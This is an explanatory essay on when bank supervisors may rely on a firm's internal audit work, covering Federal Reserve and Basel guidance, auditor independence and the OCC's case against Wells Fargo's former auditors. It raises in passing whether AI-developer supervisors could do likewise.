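# When supervisors may rely on a firm's internal audit, and whether they could at AI developers

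## What is internal audit, and why would a supervisor use its work?

Internal audit is the unit inside a company that independently assesses the company's controls, risk management and governance and reports to its board. A supervisor is a public authority that monitors individual companies continuously and can demand information and order changes; examiners are its field staff. At a bank, examiners and internal auditors often review the same loan files and the same list of problems that managers have promised to fix. No supervisor has the staff to check everything, so bank supervisors sometimes accept the auditors' work in place of some of their own testing, which is known as reliance. Reliance reduces duplicated work, but it is risky because the auditors are employed by the company under supervision. An authority that supervised the developers of the most capable AI systems would also have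 to decide whether to rely on the checks those companies run on themselves.

### What a supervisor does

A supervisor deals with one firm at a time, largely in private, and tries to act before anything goes wrong. A rule-maker, by contrast, writes requirements for every firm of a certain kind, and a court decides whether someone has already broken the law, based on evidence the parties bring.

Three federal agencies supervise banks in the United States: the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The Fed's *About Bank Supervision* likens examiners to referees, who watch the game and do not play in it. Unlike referees, though, examiners often object to things that break no rule. According to *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026), the distinctive feature of the job is that supervisors routinely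 identify unsafe practices that no statute or regulation addresses, and press the bank to change them.

Tarullo argues that rules fall short because regulators want to limit a bank's risk of failure, which nobody can measure directly the way an environmental agency measures what comes out of a chimney. Regulators therefore set limits on what they can measure, chiefly capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) and liquidity (cash and assets that sell quickly), and a bank can meet those limits while its risk grows. An outsider can learn from the balance sheet what share of the assets are property loans, but not how carefully the bank vetted the borrowers or what the buildings would fetch today. Judging the risk therefore requires someone to look inside the bank. Three sizeable US banks failed in the spring of 2023, starting with Silicon Valley Bank, and with one possible exception they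 appear to have complied with the applicable requirements for most of the period that investigators later reviewed.

When Fed examiners find a problem, their main formal tool is the matter requiring attention (MRA), a finding that the bank must correct a deficiency. More urgent problems get a matter requiring immediate attention (MRIA). MRAs are confidential, and most large banks have many open at any time, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Wall Street banks push Fed to lock in supervisory overhaul before 2028* (2026). A bank that doesn't fix the problem may eventually face a public enforcement action and fines.

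### Where internal audit sits

The usual description of internal audit's place in a company is the three lines model, which comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body. At a bank that caps its lending against office buildings, for example, the first line is the loan officers and their managers, who make the loans and have to stay under the cap. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who track the bank's total exposure to offices and object when it climbs too fast. Internal audit, the third line, checks whether the lenders respect the cap and whether the risk staff would notice a breach.

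The IIA does not count the risk staff as independent, even though their job is to challenge the lenders. Because they take part in management's decisions, it considers them "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. Internal auditors are supposed to stay out of those decisions. They may comment on a proposed control, but they do not design or run it. In the IIA's model, the three lines describe roles, so one team or even one person may hold both first- and second-line duties. The IIA reissued the model in July 2026 with boards as its primary audience, but the core structure did not change (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*).

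The audit committee is the board committee that oversees internal audit, and the chief audit executive heads the internal audit function. The fullest US account of how they should work together is the Federal Reserve's *Internal Audit Function and Its Outsourcing; Supplemental Policy Statement* (January 2013), which applies to institutions with more than $10 billion in assets. The Fed expects the committee to approve the audit plan, budget and staffing every year. It also expects the committee to approve the chief audit executive's hiring, appraisal and pay, so that executives do not set the pay of the person who audits their departments.

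### One audit from plan to follow-up

An audit of the office-lending cap would start from the audit universe, the full list of units, processes and systems the auditors could examine, which they compile from organisation charts, ledgers, product lists and similar records. Office lending might have its own entry or be part of a broad entry for commercial lending. This matters because the auditors score each entry for risk, and the score determines how often they audit it. The Fed warns that a risky activity can escape attention inside an entry with a low score. Banks commonly cover the whole universe in three or four years, but the Fed wants high-risk areas audited at least every 12 to 18 months.

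When office lending is due for audit, the auditors write a programme that sets out the objectives and the steps. They then test the design of the bank's exposure report, meaning whether it could catch a breach of the cap. It might miss one if, for example, it omits loans that the bank has approved but not yet paid out. The auditors also test how the report operates in practice, which they might do by drawing a sample of loans and tracing each one into the report.

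All of this goes into the workpapers, the records of what the auditors tested, how, and what they found. The Fed expects them to include the sampling method, the minimum sample size and the reasons for both, as well as any change of scope and any issue the auditors decided to leave out of the final report. An examiner can therefore learn things from the workpapers that the board never read. Supervisors from the main financial centres agree common standards in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The committee's *Internal audit in banks and the supervisor's relationship with auditors* (2001) says that other people must be able to check from the workpapers how the auditors did the work. With good workpapers, an examiner can also repeat an auditor's test on the same items to see whether the result holds, which is called re-performance.

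The audit report gives the conclusions and the reasons for them, usually with management's plan to fix any problems. It goes to the lending department, senior management and the audit committee. If the auditors find that the exposure report left out loans that were approved but not yet paid out, they agree on a date for the repair with the responsible manager and track its progress. When the manager says the repair is done, the auditors validate it by checking that the deficiency has been corrected as intended, and only then close the issue. For higher-risk issues, the Fed's 2013 policy calls for substantive testing over a long enough period to show that the repair lasts.

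### Internal, external and third-party audit

Internal audit is distinct from external audit, which is what people outside the field tend to think of when they hear "auditor". The external auditor is the accounting firm that gives an opinion on whether the annual financial statements are right, and it alone is responsible for that opinion. It studies a bank's controls mainly so far as they affect the accuracy of the accounts, which can be correct even if the bank has made reckless office loans. Internal audit has a much wider remit, and the external auditor may use its work when deciding how much to test. In 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission barred accounting firms from providing internal audit services to a client whose accounts they audit, and since 2009 the bar has also covered insured banks with $500 million or more in assets, even those without public shareholders.

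An audit is internal if the firm controls it, even when outsiders do the work. For instance, a bank may hire outside specialists to audit its trading models, but this is still internal audit because the bank's audit committee remains responsible for the work and the chief audit executive oversees it. In a third-party audit, an outside body that the firm does not control assesses the firm. The familiar example is the external audit of accounts, which has a narrow subject. Other third-party audits cover information security or product safety. A law may require the assessment, or the board may want a second opinion. The firm often pays for third-party audits too, so the auditor is not necessarily disinterested.

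### Four uses of audit work

A supervisor can give internal audit very little weight or a great deal. The lightest use is to read its reports. Under the Basel Committee's *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026), supervisors are to meet a bank's internal auditors periodically and may ask for audit reports to inform their own view of the bank's controls. In the office-lending case, the examiners would learn about the gap in the exposure report but would still do all the testing they had planned.

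Supervisors can also use the reports to decide what to examine. In 2001 the Basel Committee described supervisors who, once satisfied with the auditors' quality, use the reports as a primary way to identify control problems, or to identify risky areas that the auditors have not recently reviewed. Examiners might look at office lending because the auditors found a fault there, or at car loans because the auditors have not reviewed them for three years.

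Cutting the supervisor's own testing is a bigger step. Under the Federal Reserve's 2013 policy, examiners who have judged a firm's audit function effective may reduce or drop the tests they had planned in an area the auditors recently covered. For example, they might read the auditors' workpapers and repeat a few of the tests instead of drawing a new sample of office loans. In high-risk areas, they should still consider whether they need to do more.

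Supervisors rely on internal audit most heavily when checking whether a bank has corrected a problem. Suppose examiners found the hole in the exposure report and issued an MRA. The bank repairs the report, and internal audit tests the repair and finds it sound. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) tells Fed examiners to assess the auditors' validation and, if it is satisfactory, rely on it. Examiners are not to duplicate the validation unless supervisors have found the audit function ineffective or unsatisfactory, the bank has no such function, or its auditors have not validated the repair. The Fed then closes its finding against the bank using evidence from the bank's own employees.

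A supervisor relies on internal audit in the strict sense only when it reduces its own testing because of the auditors' work or lets them validate that a problem has been fixed. If examiners have merely read a mistaken audit report, they can still compare it with their own tests. If they used the report to decide where to look, they may have looked in the wrong place, but they still tested what they examined. If they dropped their own tests, the mistake may stand until a later audit or a loss exposes it. When the mistake is in a validation, the supervisor has also marked the problem as resolved.

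### Why supervisors want the help

Internal auditors' access to the firm is one reason a supervisor might use their work. The Basel Committee wants auditors to have "full and unconditional access" to a bank's records and data, including the minutes of its decision-making bodies, and the right to speak to any member of staff. Examiners can also demand a great deal of information, so the auditors' advantage comes more from familiarity with the bank than from legal power. They know which system feeds which report, and whom to ask when the numbers look strange.

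Internal auditors are also at the firm all year, while examiners may visit a small bank only every 12 to 18 months, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Understanding the Fed* (2025). In October 2026 the Fed made more banks eligible for the 18-month cycle by raising the asset limit for well-rated banks from $3 billion to $6 billion, according to Sheppard's *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion* (2026). The advantage is smaller at the largest banks, which have dedicated supervisory teams that follow them continuously. And even auditors who are in the building every day may still test a low-risk department only once in three or four years.

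A shortage of examiners is another reason to use internal audit's work. The Fed planned to shrink its supervision and regulation division in Washington from nearly 500 posts to about 350 by the end of 2026, according to a staff memo quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025). Staff of the twelve regional Reserve Banks conduct most of the Fed's examinations, as Mint's *How Trump's ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* explains, so this is not a 30% cut in examiners. The FDIC's losses fell more directly on staff who supervise banks. Its inspector general found that it lost 20% of its staff in 2025, and roughly the same share in the office that supervises complex banks, according to American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns*.

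A supervisor with fewer examiners may be more tempted to rely on internal audit, but it still needs examiners to assess the auditors' work. Under the Fed's 2013 policy, examiners review the key elements of a bank's internal audit at least once a year, including the independence of the audit committee and the quality of the workpapers. A supervisor without enough staff to test loans may also lack the staff to check whether the auditors test them properly.

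### Whose auditor?

The basic difficulty is that the firm pays the auditors and they serve its board. According to the IIA, internal audit is often described as the "eyes and ears" of the governing body. It is not appointed to protect depositors or taxpayers. Boards and auditors have safeguards against pressure from management, but an auditor free of that pressure would still work for the bank.

That matters because a bank's board and the public can reasonably want different things. Tarullo notes that when a large bank fails, society loses more than its shareholders do, and the bank does not account for the difference. Depositors with government insurance have little reason to object to the risks the bank takes. So a board may set its cap on office lending higher than the public would like. If the auditors then test the cap and truthfully report that the bank is within it, the supervisor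 still does not know whether the cap is safe.

The Basel Committee acknowledged this in 2001, when it wrote that internal auditors generally cannot challenge a bank's policies, except those on internal control, and that an imprudent policy may harm depositors. Supervisors have since asked more of internal auditors. Under the Fed's 2013 policy, auditors evaluate whether the bank's risk limits are reasonable, and the Basel Committee now says that auditors can influence business decisions by challenging management, though they should not interfere in those decisions. The board still makes the final decision on how much risk to take.

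For this reason, the Basel Committee attaches a caution to its first principle on internal audit. It notes that supervisors and internal auditors share an interest in a bank's controls, but "have distinct mandates and make independent judgements and assessments". A supervisor should remain able to challenge the auditors' work, however highly it rates them. The Basel Committee also warns banks that an audit committee should not conclude that its auditors are doing well solely because the supervisor has found no weaknesses in them. If the examiners have dropped their own tests because the auditors reported no problems, the audit committee and the examiners are relying on each other, and it is possible that nobody has checked the auditors' work.

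## When may a supervisor rely on internal audit?

An examiner who drops a test because the internal auditors have already done it needs reason to think they tested the right things and did it properly. The Federal Reserve's 2013 policy statement, SR 13-1, sets out its conditions for relying on internal audit as a series of decisions. Other authorities mostly tell supervisors to assess internal audit and let them decide what to do with the result.

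### The Federal Reserve's test

The Fed wrote the statement after its staff had watched bank auditors at work during and after the 2008 financial crisis. It wanted to improve auditing and make more use of it. A month after publication, Garrison and Farley (2013) told bankers in *Supplemental Guidance on the Internal Audit Function and its Outsourcing* that one of the Fed's priorities was to look for opportunities for examiners to "leverage" the auditors' work.

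Examiners first judge whether the audit function as a whole is effective, and tell the chief audit executive their conclusion. Under Federal Reserve policy, a function generally counts as effective if its structure and practices are consistent with the 2013 statement and with an earlier one that the US banking agencies issued in 2003. A function that does not follow the 2013 practices generally counts as ineffective, and examiners then do not rely on any of its audits, even if an individual audit is excellent. The Fed holds the work of outside auditors hired by the bank to the same standard.

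The Fed expects internal auditors to do much more than test samples, so a team that tests loan files accurately but never challenges anyone could fail to meet its expectations. Auditors should look for weaknesses that recur across the bank and report the pattern to the audit committee. If several departments let former employees keep their passwords, for example, the committee should hear about one bank-wide problem instead of several small ones. When the bank replaces a computer system, the auditors should check that the change has not disabled a working control. They should also assess how managers, including the most senior, run the bank. They may recommend that the bank restrict a line of business until managers have put effective controls in place.

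Examiners may judge an internal audit function effective even if it has faults, such as needing to document its risk assessments or workpapers better, so long as the faults do not affect a critical part of the function. If they do, the whole function is ineffective and examiners cannot use any of the auditors' work. The Fed does not define "critical", so examiners have to use their judgement.

The grade comes from the most recent examination of internal audit, which may have taken place some time ago. To keep it current, examiners monitor the function continuously and review four key elements at least once a year:

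- the adequacy and independence of the audit committee
- the independence, competence and quality of the audit function
- the quality and scope of the audit methodology, audit plan and risk assessment
- the adequacy of the audit programmes and the standards for workpapers

In the yearly review, examiners look for significant changes and new concerns. For example, if a bank has lost its chief audit executive and half of the specialists who audited its trading models, the examiners would have to ask whether the old grade still applies to the current staff.

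A good grade makes reliance possible, but examiners still have to decide area by area. They may rely on the auditors in areas where the auditors have recently worked. Garrison and Farley told bankers that reliance would depend on the scope and timing of the audit work. The Fed doesn't say how many months count as "recent", and the audit schedule doesn't settle it, since an audit of a low-risk department can be nearly four years old before the next one is due. An audit's scope can also be narrower than its title suggests. An audit with "payments" in its title may have covered how staff approve transfers but not how the bank screens them for fraud.

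When the audit is recent and covers the relevant areas, examiners can reduce or drop the tests they had scheduled. The Fed says they "may choose to rely" on it, so even a bank with excellent auditors has no right to lighter testing.

In high-risk areas, examiners also have to consider whether to do additional work themselves, even if they rate the internal audit function effective and think the audit in question is reliable. The Fed does not explain why, but the likely reason is that even good auditors miss errors, and a missed error costs far more on a derivatives desk than in the department that leases the bank's offices. The requirement is fairly weak, because an examiner who considers doing more work and decides against it has complied.

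The Federal Reserve's *Supplemental Policy Statement on the Internal Audit Function and Its Outsourcing* (2013) appears to be still in force. According to its cover letter, the Fed last revised the statement on 1 October 2025, to remove references to reputational risk. Nothing in the letter indicates that the Fed has withdrawn the statement or changed the reliance test. The Federal Reserve's *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) makes reliance the default for one use of audit work, confirming that a bank has fixed a problem.

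### One bank, two audits

Suppose a bank has $40 billion in assets. Examiners graded its audit function effective at the last examination, and this year's review of the four elements found nothing new. The auditors finished an audit of payments five months ago. They last audited the trading desk three years ago, soon after it opened, when its four traders dealt in government bonds. The desk now has thirty traders and deals in interest-rate derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on interest rates. Examiners plan to review both areas this spring.

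The examiners had scheduled three tests in payments, to check whether two people approve every large transfer, whether the bank's records match the payment network's at the end of each day, and whether the controls on a new instant-payment service work. The examiners learn from the workpapers that the auditors tested the approvals and the daily matching on reasonable samples. The auditors did not test the instant-payment service because it opened after the audit ended.

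The examiners drop the approval test and test the instant-payment service in full. They also check the daily matching themselves for a few days, because they consider payments a high-risk area at this bank and an unnoticed error could send out a lot of money. Other examiners might have dropped the matching test too, or kept all three, and the Fed's rule allows any of these choices.

On the trading desk, the examiners do all the testing they had planned. The audit function is graded effective here, as it is in payments, but its work on the desk is three years old and covered what was in practice a different business. If the auditors had reviewed the desk last month, the examiners could have considered testing less, though they would also have had to consider whether such a risky area needed extra work.

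The old audit should also make the examiners question the auditors' work. The Federal Reserve wants auditors to update their risk assessments at least once a year, including for new or changed businesses, and to audit high-risk areas at least every 18 months, which is half the time since this desk's last audit. The auditors may still score the desk as if four people were trading government bonds, in which case their risk assessment is out of date, or they may score it as high-risk and be behind schedule. The delay could be acceptable if the bank plans its audits each year around the most significant risks instead of following a fixed cycle. Auditors at such a bank may postpone the audit of one of those risks if the audit committee approves the exception, and the examiners would ask to see the approval.

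If there was no approval, the examiners have found a fault in the audit plan or the risk assessment, both of which they review every year. A single overlooked desk might only call for an improvement. But if the auditors regularly fall behind on new businesses, examiners could reasonably decide that the fault is critical and grade the whole function ineffective. They could then no longer rely on the payments audit either, even though that audit hasn't changed.

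### Is a single grade too blunt?

If a firm's auditors neglected its trading desk because they lacked independence, there is a reasonable case for rejecting their payments audit too, even though throwing out a good audit looks wasteful. Examiners can check the tests that appear in the workpapers, but they will find it much harder to discover a test that an executive talked the auditors out of doing. If that happened in trading, it could have happened in payments too. And if examiners could pick individual audits from a function they distrusted, they might pick the tidiest ones.

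The case for rejecting all of an audit function's work is weaker when the problem is a lack of skill. A bank may have excellent payments auditors but none who understand derivatives. Examiners can infer little about the payments work from that gap, yet a failing grade prevents them from relying on either. A pass-or-fail grade also gives short-staffed examiners a reason to pass a doubtful function, because if they fail it they have to do all the testing themselves.

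How much these objections matter depends partly on how accurate the grades are. When the Fed issued its 2013 statement, it published no figures on how often an internal audit function that examiners had graded effective later turned out to be unsound.

### The other US rules

The 2003 statement came from the Fed, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the FDIC and the agency that then supervised savings institutions. Its four parts cover the internal audit function, outsourcing, the independence of the external accountant, and guidance for examiners. It tells examiners to assess the quality and scope of a bank's internal audit and expects the bank to give them full and timely access to the auditors and their workpapers. If the function does not meet the bank's needs, examiners consider whether to change the scope of their own examination.

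That ties the examiners' workload to the quality of the auditing, but it sets no pass-or-fail grade for deciding whether they may rely on the auditing. The 2013 statement added a rule for reliance and otherwise builds on the 2003 guidance, which remains in effect. At banks below the 2013 statement's $10 billion threshold, Fed examiners have the 2003 guidance but not the rule for reliance.

The OCC, which supervises national banks, did not join the 2013 statement, but it also permits reliance and lets examiners adjust how much they rely. Its examiners use the *Comptroller's Handbook*, which includes a booklet on internal and external audits. They grade a bank's audit work on a scale and consider the grade when deciding how much other examination work to do. If they doubt the auditors' work, they expand their own procedures.

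### What the Basel Committee asks of supervisors

The Basel Committee's guidance is broader than the Fed's and less definite about reliance. It consists of 20 principles, which the Committee has carried over into the internal audit chapter of its consolidated guidelines, *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026). The first 15 describe what a bank's audit function should look like, and the last five what the supervisor should do.

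Principle 16 asks supervisors to communicate regularly with the bank's internal auditors, so that they can discuss risks, understand how the bank is dealing with them, and follow its response to known weaknesses. Under principle 17, supervisors regularly assess whether internal audit has enough standing and authority in the bank and operates according to sound principles. The Basel Committee lists nine things for them to consider:

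1. the basic features of the function
2. its standing and authority within the bank
3. whether it has a charter, and what the charter contains
4. the scope of its work and what it produces
5. the corporate governance arrangements that apply to it
6. how it fits into the wider banking group
7. the competence, experience and expertise of its staff
8. how the bank pays the head of audit and the key auditors
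9. any audit work that the bank has outsourced

This list overlaps substantially with the four elements that Fed examiners review each year. The Basel list has separate entries for pay, the charter and the banking group, whereas the Fed's list includes audit programmes and workpaper standards, which are closer to the evidence behind a particular audit. The Basel list has no equivalent of the Fed's condition that the auditors must have worked recently in the area under examination. A supervisor could review all nine items at the bank with the neglected trading desk and form a favourable view of its auditors without learning whether their three-year-old audit was still useful.

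The last three principles cover what supervisors do after the assessment. Under principle 18, supervisors should report to the board every weakness they find in internal audit and require the bank to correct it. If the function is inadequate, the board has to produce a written plan to fix it, which the supervisor reviews and can send back for changes. Under principle 19, the supervisor considers what the assessment means for its view of the bank's risks and for its own work, including where it sends staff. Under principle 20, supervisors should be ready to set a deadline, require written progress reports and take formal action, in public if necessary.

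The Committee says the assessment will let supervisors "determine the extent to which they will use the work" of internal audit. It does not say how good the function must be before they use its work, or which tests they may drop as a result. It suggests that supervisors may benefit from a grading system, mainly to compare banks with each other and over time, but it attaches no consequence to any grade. A supervisor following Basel could grade the function in the example as mediocre and still use its payments audit, but a Fed examiner who had graded the function ineffective could not use that audit.

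The lack of a threshold suits a committee whose members supervise very different banking systems with very different numbers of staff. It also means that a supervisor can rely heavily on a weak audit function without clearly breaching the Basel guidance.

The Committee is firmer about the supervisor's right to challenge the auditors' work regardless of the assessment, including through on-site checks at the bank. This right is a useful protection, but only if supervisors use it. In the payments example, the examiners could go back and run the approval test they had dropped, and the bank could not object that its auditors had a good grade.

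None of this binds a national supervisor. The Basel Committee's *Consolidated guidelines and sound practices* (2026) explains that the Committee has no supranational authority and that its decisions have no legal force. The Committee encourages members to adopt its guidelines in full, especially for banks that operate internationally. Its programme for checking whether members have adopted its main standards does not cover guidelines such as these.

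### How the Basel guidance changed

In its 2001 paper, the Basel Committee said that supervisors should evaluate internal audit's work and, if satisfied, could "rely" on it "to identify areas of potential risk". This is mostly guidance on where to look, so it permits less than the word "rely" suggests. The Committee came closer to permitting reliance in the strict sense when it discussed capital. It said that a supervisor reviewing how a bank assesses its own capital needs could draw on the auditors' review if they had done the work adequately for that purpose. This condition resembles the Fed's later concern with the scope of an audit.

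After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee replaced the paper with *The internal audit function in banks* (2012), which contains the 20 principles. The changes are clearest in the current text, since the Committee says it did not alter its policies when it consolidated them. The Committee dropped the permission to rely "if satisfied" from the principles for supervisors and replaced it with the broader statement that supervisors decide how far to use audit work, which could mean anything from reading a report to cancelling a test. The 2001 condition was vague, but under it a supervisor should at least be satisfied before relying on the work.

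In other respects the Committee became more demanding. Its 2001 principles on supervisors' dealings with internal auditors covered evaluating the auditors' work and talking to them. They did not ask supervisors to report weaknesses to the board, require a written plan to fix them, or follow up on that plan. They also did not include a right for supervisors to challenge the auditors' work regardless of how they had assessed it. In 2001 the Committee also accepted a bank's audit function being under the chief executive's direct control, but it now wants the function to answer to the board or its audit committee.

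The Committee also expects more than it used to when a bank changes its head of internal audit. In 2001 it thought a bank should, as good practice, tell the supervisor when the head left, and it suggested a meeting if the bank had removed that person. It now says that banks should promptly tell supervisors about both appointments and departures, and that supervisors should consider meeting any former head to discuss why they left.

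The 2026 text, by contrast, mainly consolidates earlier guidance. The Basel Committee gathered 76 guidelines and papers on sound practice into 13 modules and cut the volume by about three quarters, removing outdated and duplicate material. The internal audit chapter, dated 1 January 2026, draws on the 2012 guidance. When the Committee released the draft for comment in February, it warned that some chapters might not match every member's current views, because it had tried not to introduce new expectations. It had finalised the collection by mid-November 2026, when the Bank of Japan posted a notice about the final version and a consultation on a technical amendment.

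### Banks and insurers in the European Union

The main EU guidance on bank governance is addressed to the banks. It comes from the European Banking Authority (EBA), which expects banks to have an independent internal audit function. In November 2026, the EBA issued revised guidelines to replace those of 2021. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *European Banking Authority Publishes Final Revised Guidelines On Internal Governance* (2026), they take effect two months after they are published in all EU languages and are not legally binding, though banks must make every effort to comply.

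The changes that A&O Shearman lists concern matters such as the duties of senior managers, branches of non-EU banks, and conflicts of interest when a chief executive becomes chair of the same bank. None of them covers when supervisors may accept audit work in place of their own. Supervisors should assess internal audit under separate EBA guidelines on the supervisory review of banks, much as they should under Basel. An EU bank supervisor can therefore count on a bank having an audit function, but the governance guidelines contain no test like the Fed's.

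EU insurance law is similar. Article 47 of the Solvency II Directive, the main EU law on the supervision of insurers, requires every insurer to have an effective internal audit function that is objective and independent of the operational functions. The auditors evaluate the insurer's internal controls and report their findings and recommendations to its governing body, which decides what to do about them. Supervisors can obtain those findings under their general powers to demand information. But the article sets no conditions under which supervisors may rely on the auditors' work to reduce their own checks.

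## How independent is an auditor whom the firm employs?

Banking and insurance supervisors want internal audit to be independent, yet the firm under audit pays the auditors' salaries, so "independent" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. The Basel Committee uses the IIA's definition, in which independence is freedom from conditions that threaten the auditors' ability to work without bias. Objectivity is a state of mind in which auditors believe in their own conclusions, do not compromise on quality, and do not let anyone else's judgement replace theirs.

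Independence and objectivity can each exist without the other. Auditors who answer to the head of lending might still write an honest report on lending, even if it hurt their careers. Auditors who answer only to the board might soften the same report because they like the head of lending or hope to work there. A supervisor can check independence by reading the organisation chart and the pay policy, but objectivity is a state of mind, which nobody can inspect. So the rules mostly govern the auditors' position, in the hope that auditors with little to fear or gain from managers will be objective.

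### The safeguards and the pressures they answer

A chief audit executive usually has two reporting lines. The functional line runs to the audit committee and, under the Federal Reserve's 2013 policy, covers the audit plan, the findings, and the chief audit executive's performance and pay. It protects against an executive who wants to suppress a finding or remove an embarrassing audit from the plan. The committee should also meet the chief audit executive without senior managers present when it needs to.

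The administrative line covers everyday matters such as expenses and office arrangements, which part-time directors are badly placed to handle. The Fed prefers that the chief audit executive report to the chief executive on these matters. The chief financial officer is a riskier choice, because auditors regularly examine the finance department. If a bank picks anyone other than the chief executive, the audit committee should record the reasons and check at least once a year that the arrangement has not swayed the chief audit executive. The chief executive is not fully neutral either, so the audit plan and the findings are reported through the other line.

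Board control of hiring, appraisal and pay guards against a cruder pressure, since an executive who sets an auditor's bonus can influence the auditor without making threats. The board deals directly only with the head of internal audit, so for the rest of the audit staff, the Basel Committee adds that the business lines and the risk and compliance staff should have no part in setting the pay of the people who audit them. The form of pay matters too, because a bonus that rose with mortgage sales, for example, would give auditors a reason not to ask how staff made the sales.

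Managers can also defeat an audit by withholding records. The board's audit committee approves the charter that gives auditors their right of access, so a manager who refuses them is defying the board.

Auditors may not design or run controls, because they would then have a personal stake in finding that those controls work. Barr-Pulliam (2019), in *The effect of continuous auditing and role duality*, tested a related separation on 188 practising internal auditors. Some considered an audit function that separated checking from advising, and others considered one that combined them. The auditors thought managers were least likely to manipulate earnings when the function separated the roles and also audited continuously. Because the study measured what auditors expect of managers, it is only indirect evidence about the auditors' own honesty.

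Without a cooling-off period, a payments manager who moved to internal audit could end up auditing payments. The Fed bars recruits from elsewhere in the bank from auditing their old responsibilities for their first year, while the Basel Committee asks for a "sufficiently long" gap and gives no figure. The Committee also suggests rotating auditors between tasks, since years of the same work can dull their judgement. Cooling-off periods don't cover the job an auditor takes next, which is subject only to the general duty to avoid conflicts of interest.

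The ban on hiring the external auditor to do internal audit prevents a different kind of self-review. An accounting firm that did both jobs would be relying on its own staff whenever it used internal audit's work, and it would risk losing a second fee if it upset the client.

### The case against Wells Fargo's auditors

Wells Fargo had several of these safeguards during one of the largest scandals in US banking. Thousands of its employees, under pressure to meet unreasonable sales goals, opened millions of accounts that customers had not authorised, moved customers' money without consent and falsified customers' details. The scandal broke in September 2016, when the bank announced settlements.

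In January 2020 the OCC brought charges against David Julian, the former chief auditor, and Paul McLinko, the executive who oversaw audits of the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches. It alleged that both had known about the misconduct for years but had neither identified it in their audits nor reported it to senior managers and the board. The OCC sought penalties of $2 million from Julian and $500,000 from McLinko.

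An administrative law judge, who hears such cases within the executive branch, held a 38-day hearing and in December 2022 recommended fines of $7 million and $1.5 million. In January 2025, Michael Hsu, the agency's acting head, imposed those fines and issued cease-and-desist orders in the OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025). He rejected the judge's recommendation to ban Julian from banking.

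**Coverage.** The bank's risk committee, whose meetings Julian attended, rated sales conduct among the bank's highest risks from 2014 to 2016. In 2014 the auditors examined telephone and online sales, but not sales in the branches, where the misconduct was happening. For 2015 they planned only one audit that would have covered branch sales, a review of how branches opened accounts. In June 2015 the OCC issued five MRAs on sales practices, one of which told the auditors to reassess their coverage, and the bank named McLinko as an executive accountable for the response. That October, McLinko approved removing sales practices from the planned audit. The audit committee's papers in November 2015 and February 2016 still described the audit as covering them. Julian testified that he learned of the change only in March 2016. That same month, according to the OCC's charges, the auditors rated the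 controls over account opening "effective".

**Escalation.** In May 2015, shortly after the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank over its sales practices, Julian told the board's risk committee that audit work had found no systemic problem. The OCC found that he repeatedly assured the audit committee that controls were generally effective, without mentioning that no audit was designed to detect the misconduct. Julian argued that the directors had already learned of the problem from others, and that repeating it would have obscured more useful information. The OCC replied that an auditor must keep reporting a continuing problem even if others know about it.

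Julian was a non-voting member of a committee that advised on whether to cut executives' bonuses because of how they had handled risk. In 2016 the committee recommended cutting the bonus of the Community Bank's risk officer by 4%, or $9,100. The OCC found no evidence that Julian had raised the five "matters requiring attention", a consultant's critical report, or his own department's view that the management of sales practices needed improvement.

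The OCC made a finding about independence against McLinko alone. He wanted the division's executives to see the auditors as "more of a partner" than as auditors. He told the executives about a problem in one audit and promised that it would not reach the board. The final version of an audit report kept changes that the division's risk officer had made to the draft. McLinko also told the risk officer what he had discussed with OCC examiners, and asked her not to bring up audit and the bank's risk culture together when she met them.

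### The settlement, and how far to trust the findings

Both men appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. In April 2025 the OCC (2025) announced settlements that ended the appeal. The penalties were $100,000 for Julian and $50,000 for McLinko, and each man received a personal cease-and-desist order. The agency had new leadership by then, and neither man admitted wrongdoing, according to Inman's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive* (2025). No federal court ruled on whether the findings were right.

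In American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, Julian said the OCC raised the proposed penalty because he would not settle, and blamed the auditors to hide its own poor supervision. Some evidence supports the second complaint. The OCC acknowledged in April 2017 that it had not acted on the sales practices in a timely and effective way. In May 2015 one of its examiners had written in an email that the issue was management, not audit coverage, and that the agency was trying to "pin the tail" on the wrong donkey. OCC examiners later gave much of the testimony against Julian, as both expert and fact witnesses. The OCC maintains that its case was fully supported.

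Even so, the central facts do not depend on the OCC's judgement. When the scandal broke, Julian wrote to a colleague that he did not think the auditors had tested for this kind of activity in the Community Bank. In 2018 he testified that he was not claiming the auditors had done enough, although he now attributes that remark to hindsight. The dispute is mainly about how much of this was Julian's fault.

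### Why the safeguards did not suffice

On paper, Julian's position was close to what the Fed recommends. According to the OCC's charges, he reported to the chair of the audit committee, and to the chief executive on administrative matters, and had unrestricted access to records and staff. The audit charter required the auditors to check that pay schemes encouraged proper behaviour. The OCC did not find that anyone had withheld documents from Julian or threatened his pay.

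The auditors' access to information did not help because they did not use what they had. In August 2013, for example, McLinko received a report of 822 sales-integrity violations in the Community Bank in a single quarter. The reporting line to the audit committee did not help either, because directors learned only what the auditors chose to tell them.

The safeguards were also strongest for Julian, who was furthest from the branches and had a direct line to the board. McLinko, who dealt with the Community Bank's executives, reached the board only through Julian. When McLinko narrowed the 2015 audit, the mistaken description of it was passed up the approved reporting channel for months. A supervisor who checked only the chief auditor's reporting lines would not have found the problem.

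Lost independence explains only part of the failure. In Wells Fargo's *Board Report* of April 2017, the bank's independent directors described auditors who took a narrow view of their job. The auditors tested whether the bank caught and dismissed offenders, were reassured when it did, and left the business to examine the causes of the misconduct. When they reviewed branch pay plans in 2012, they read the plan documents but did not interview bankers about their effects. They also relied on a quality-control team inside the Community Bank instead of auditing branches themselves, until they found in 2014 that the team had still not fixed faults from 2012. Auditors could do all of this in good faith, and a better reporting line would not have corrected it.

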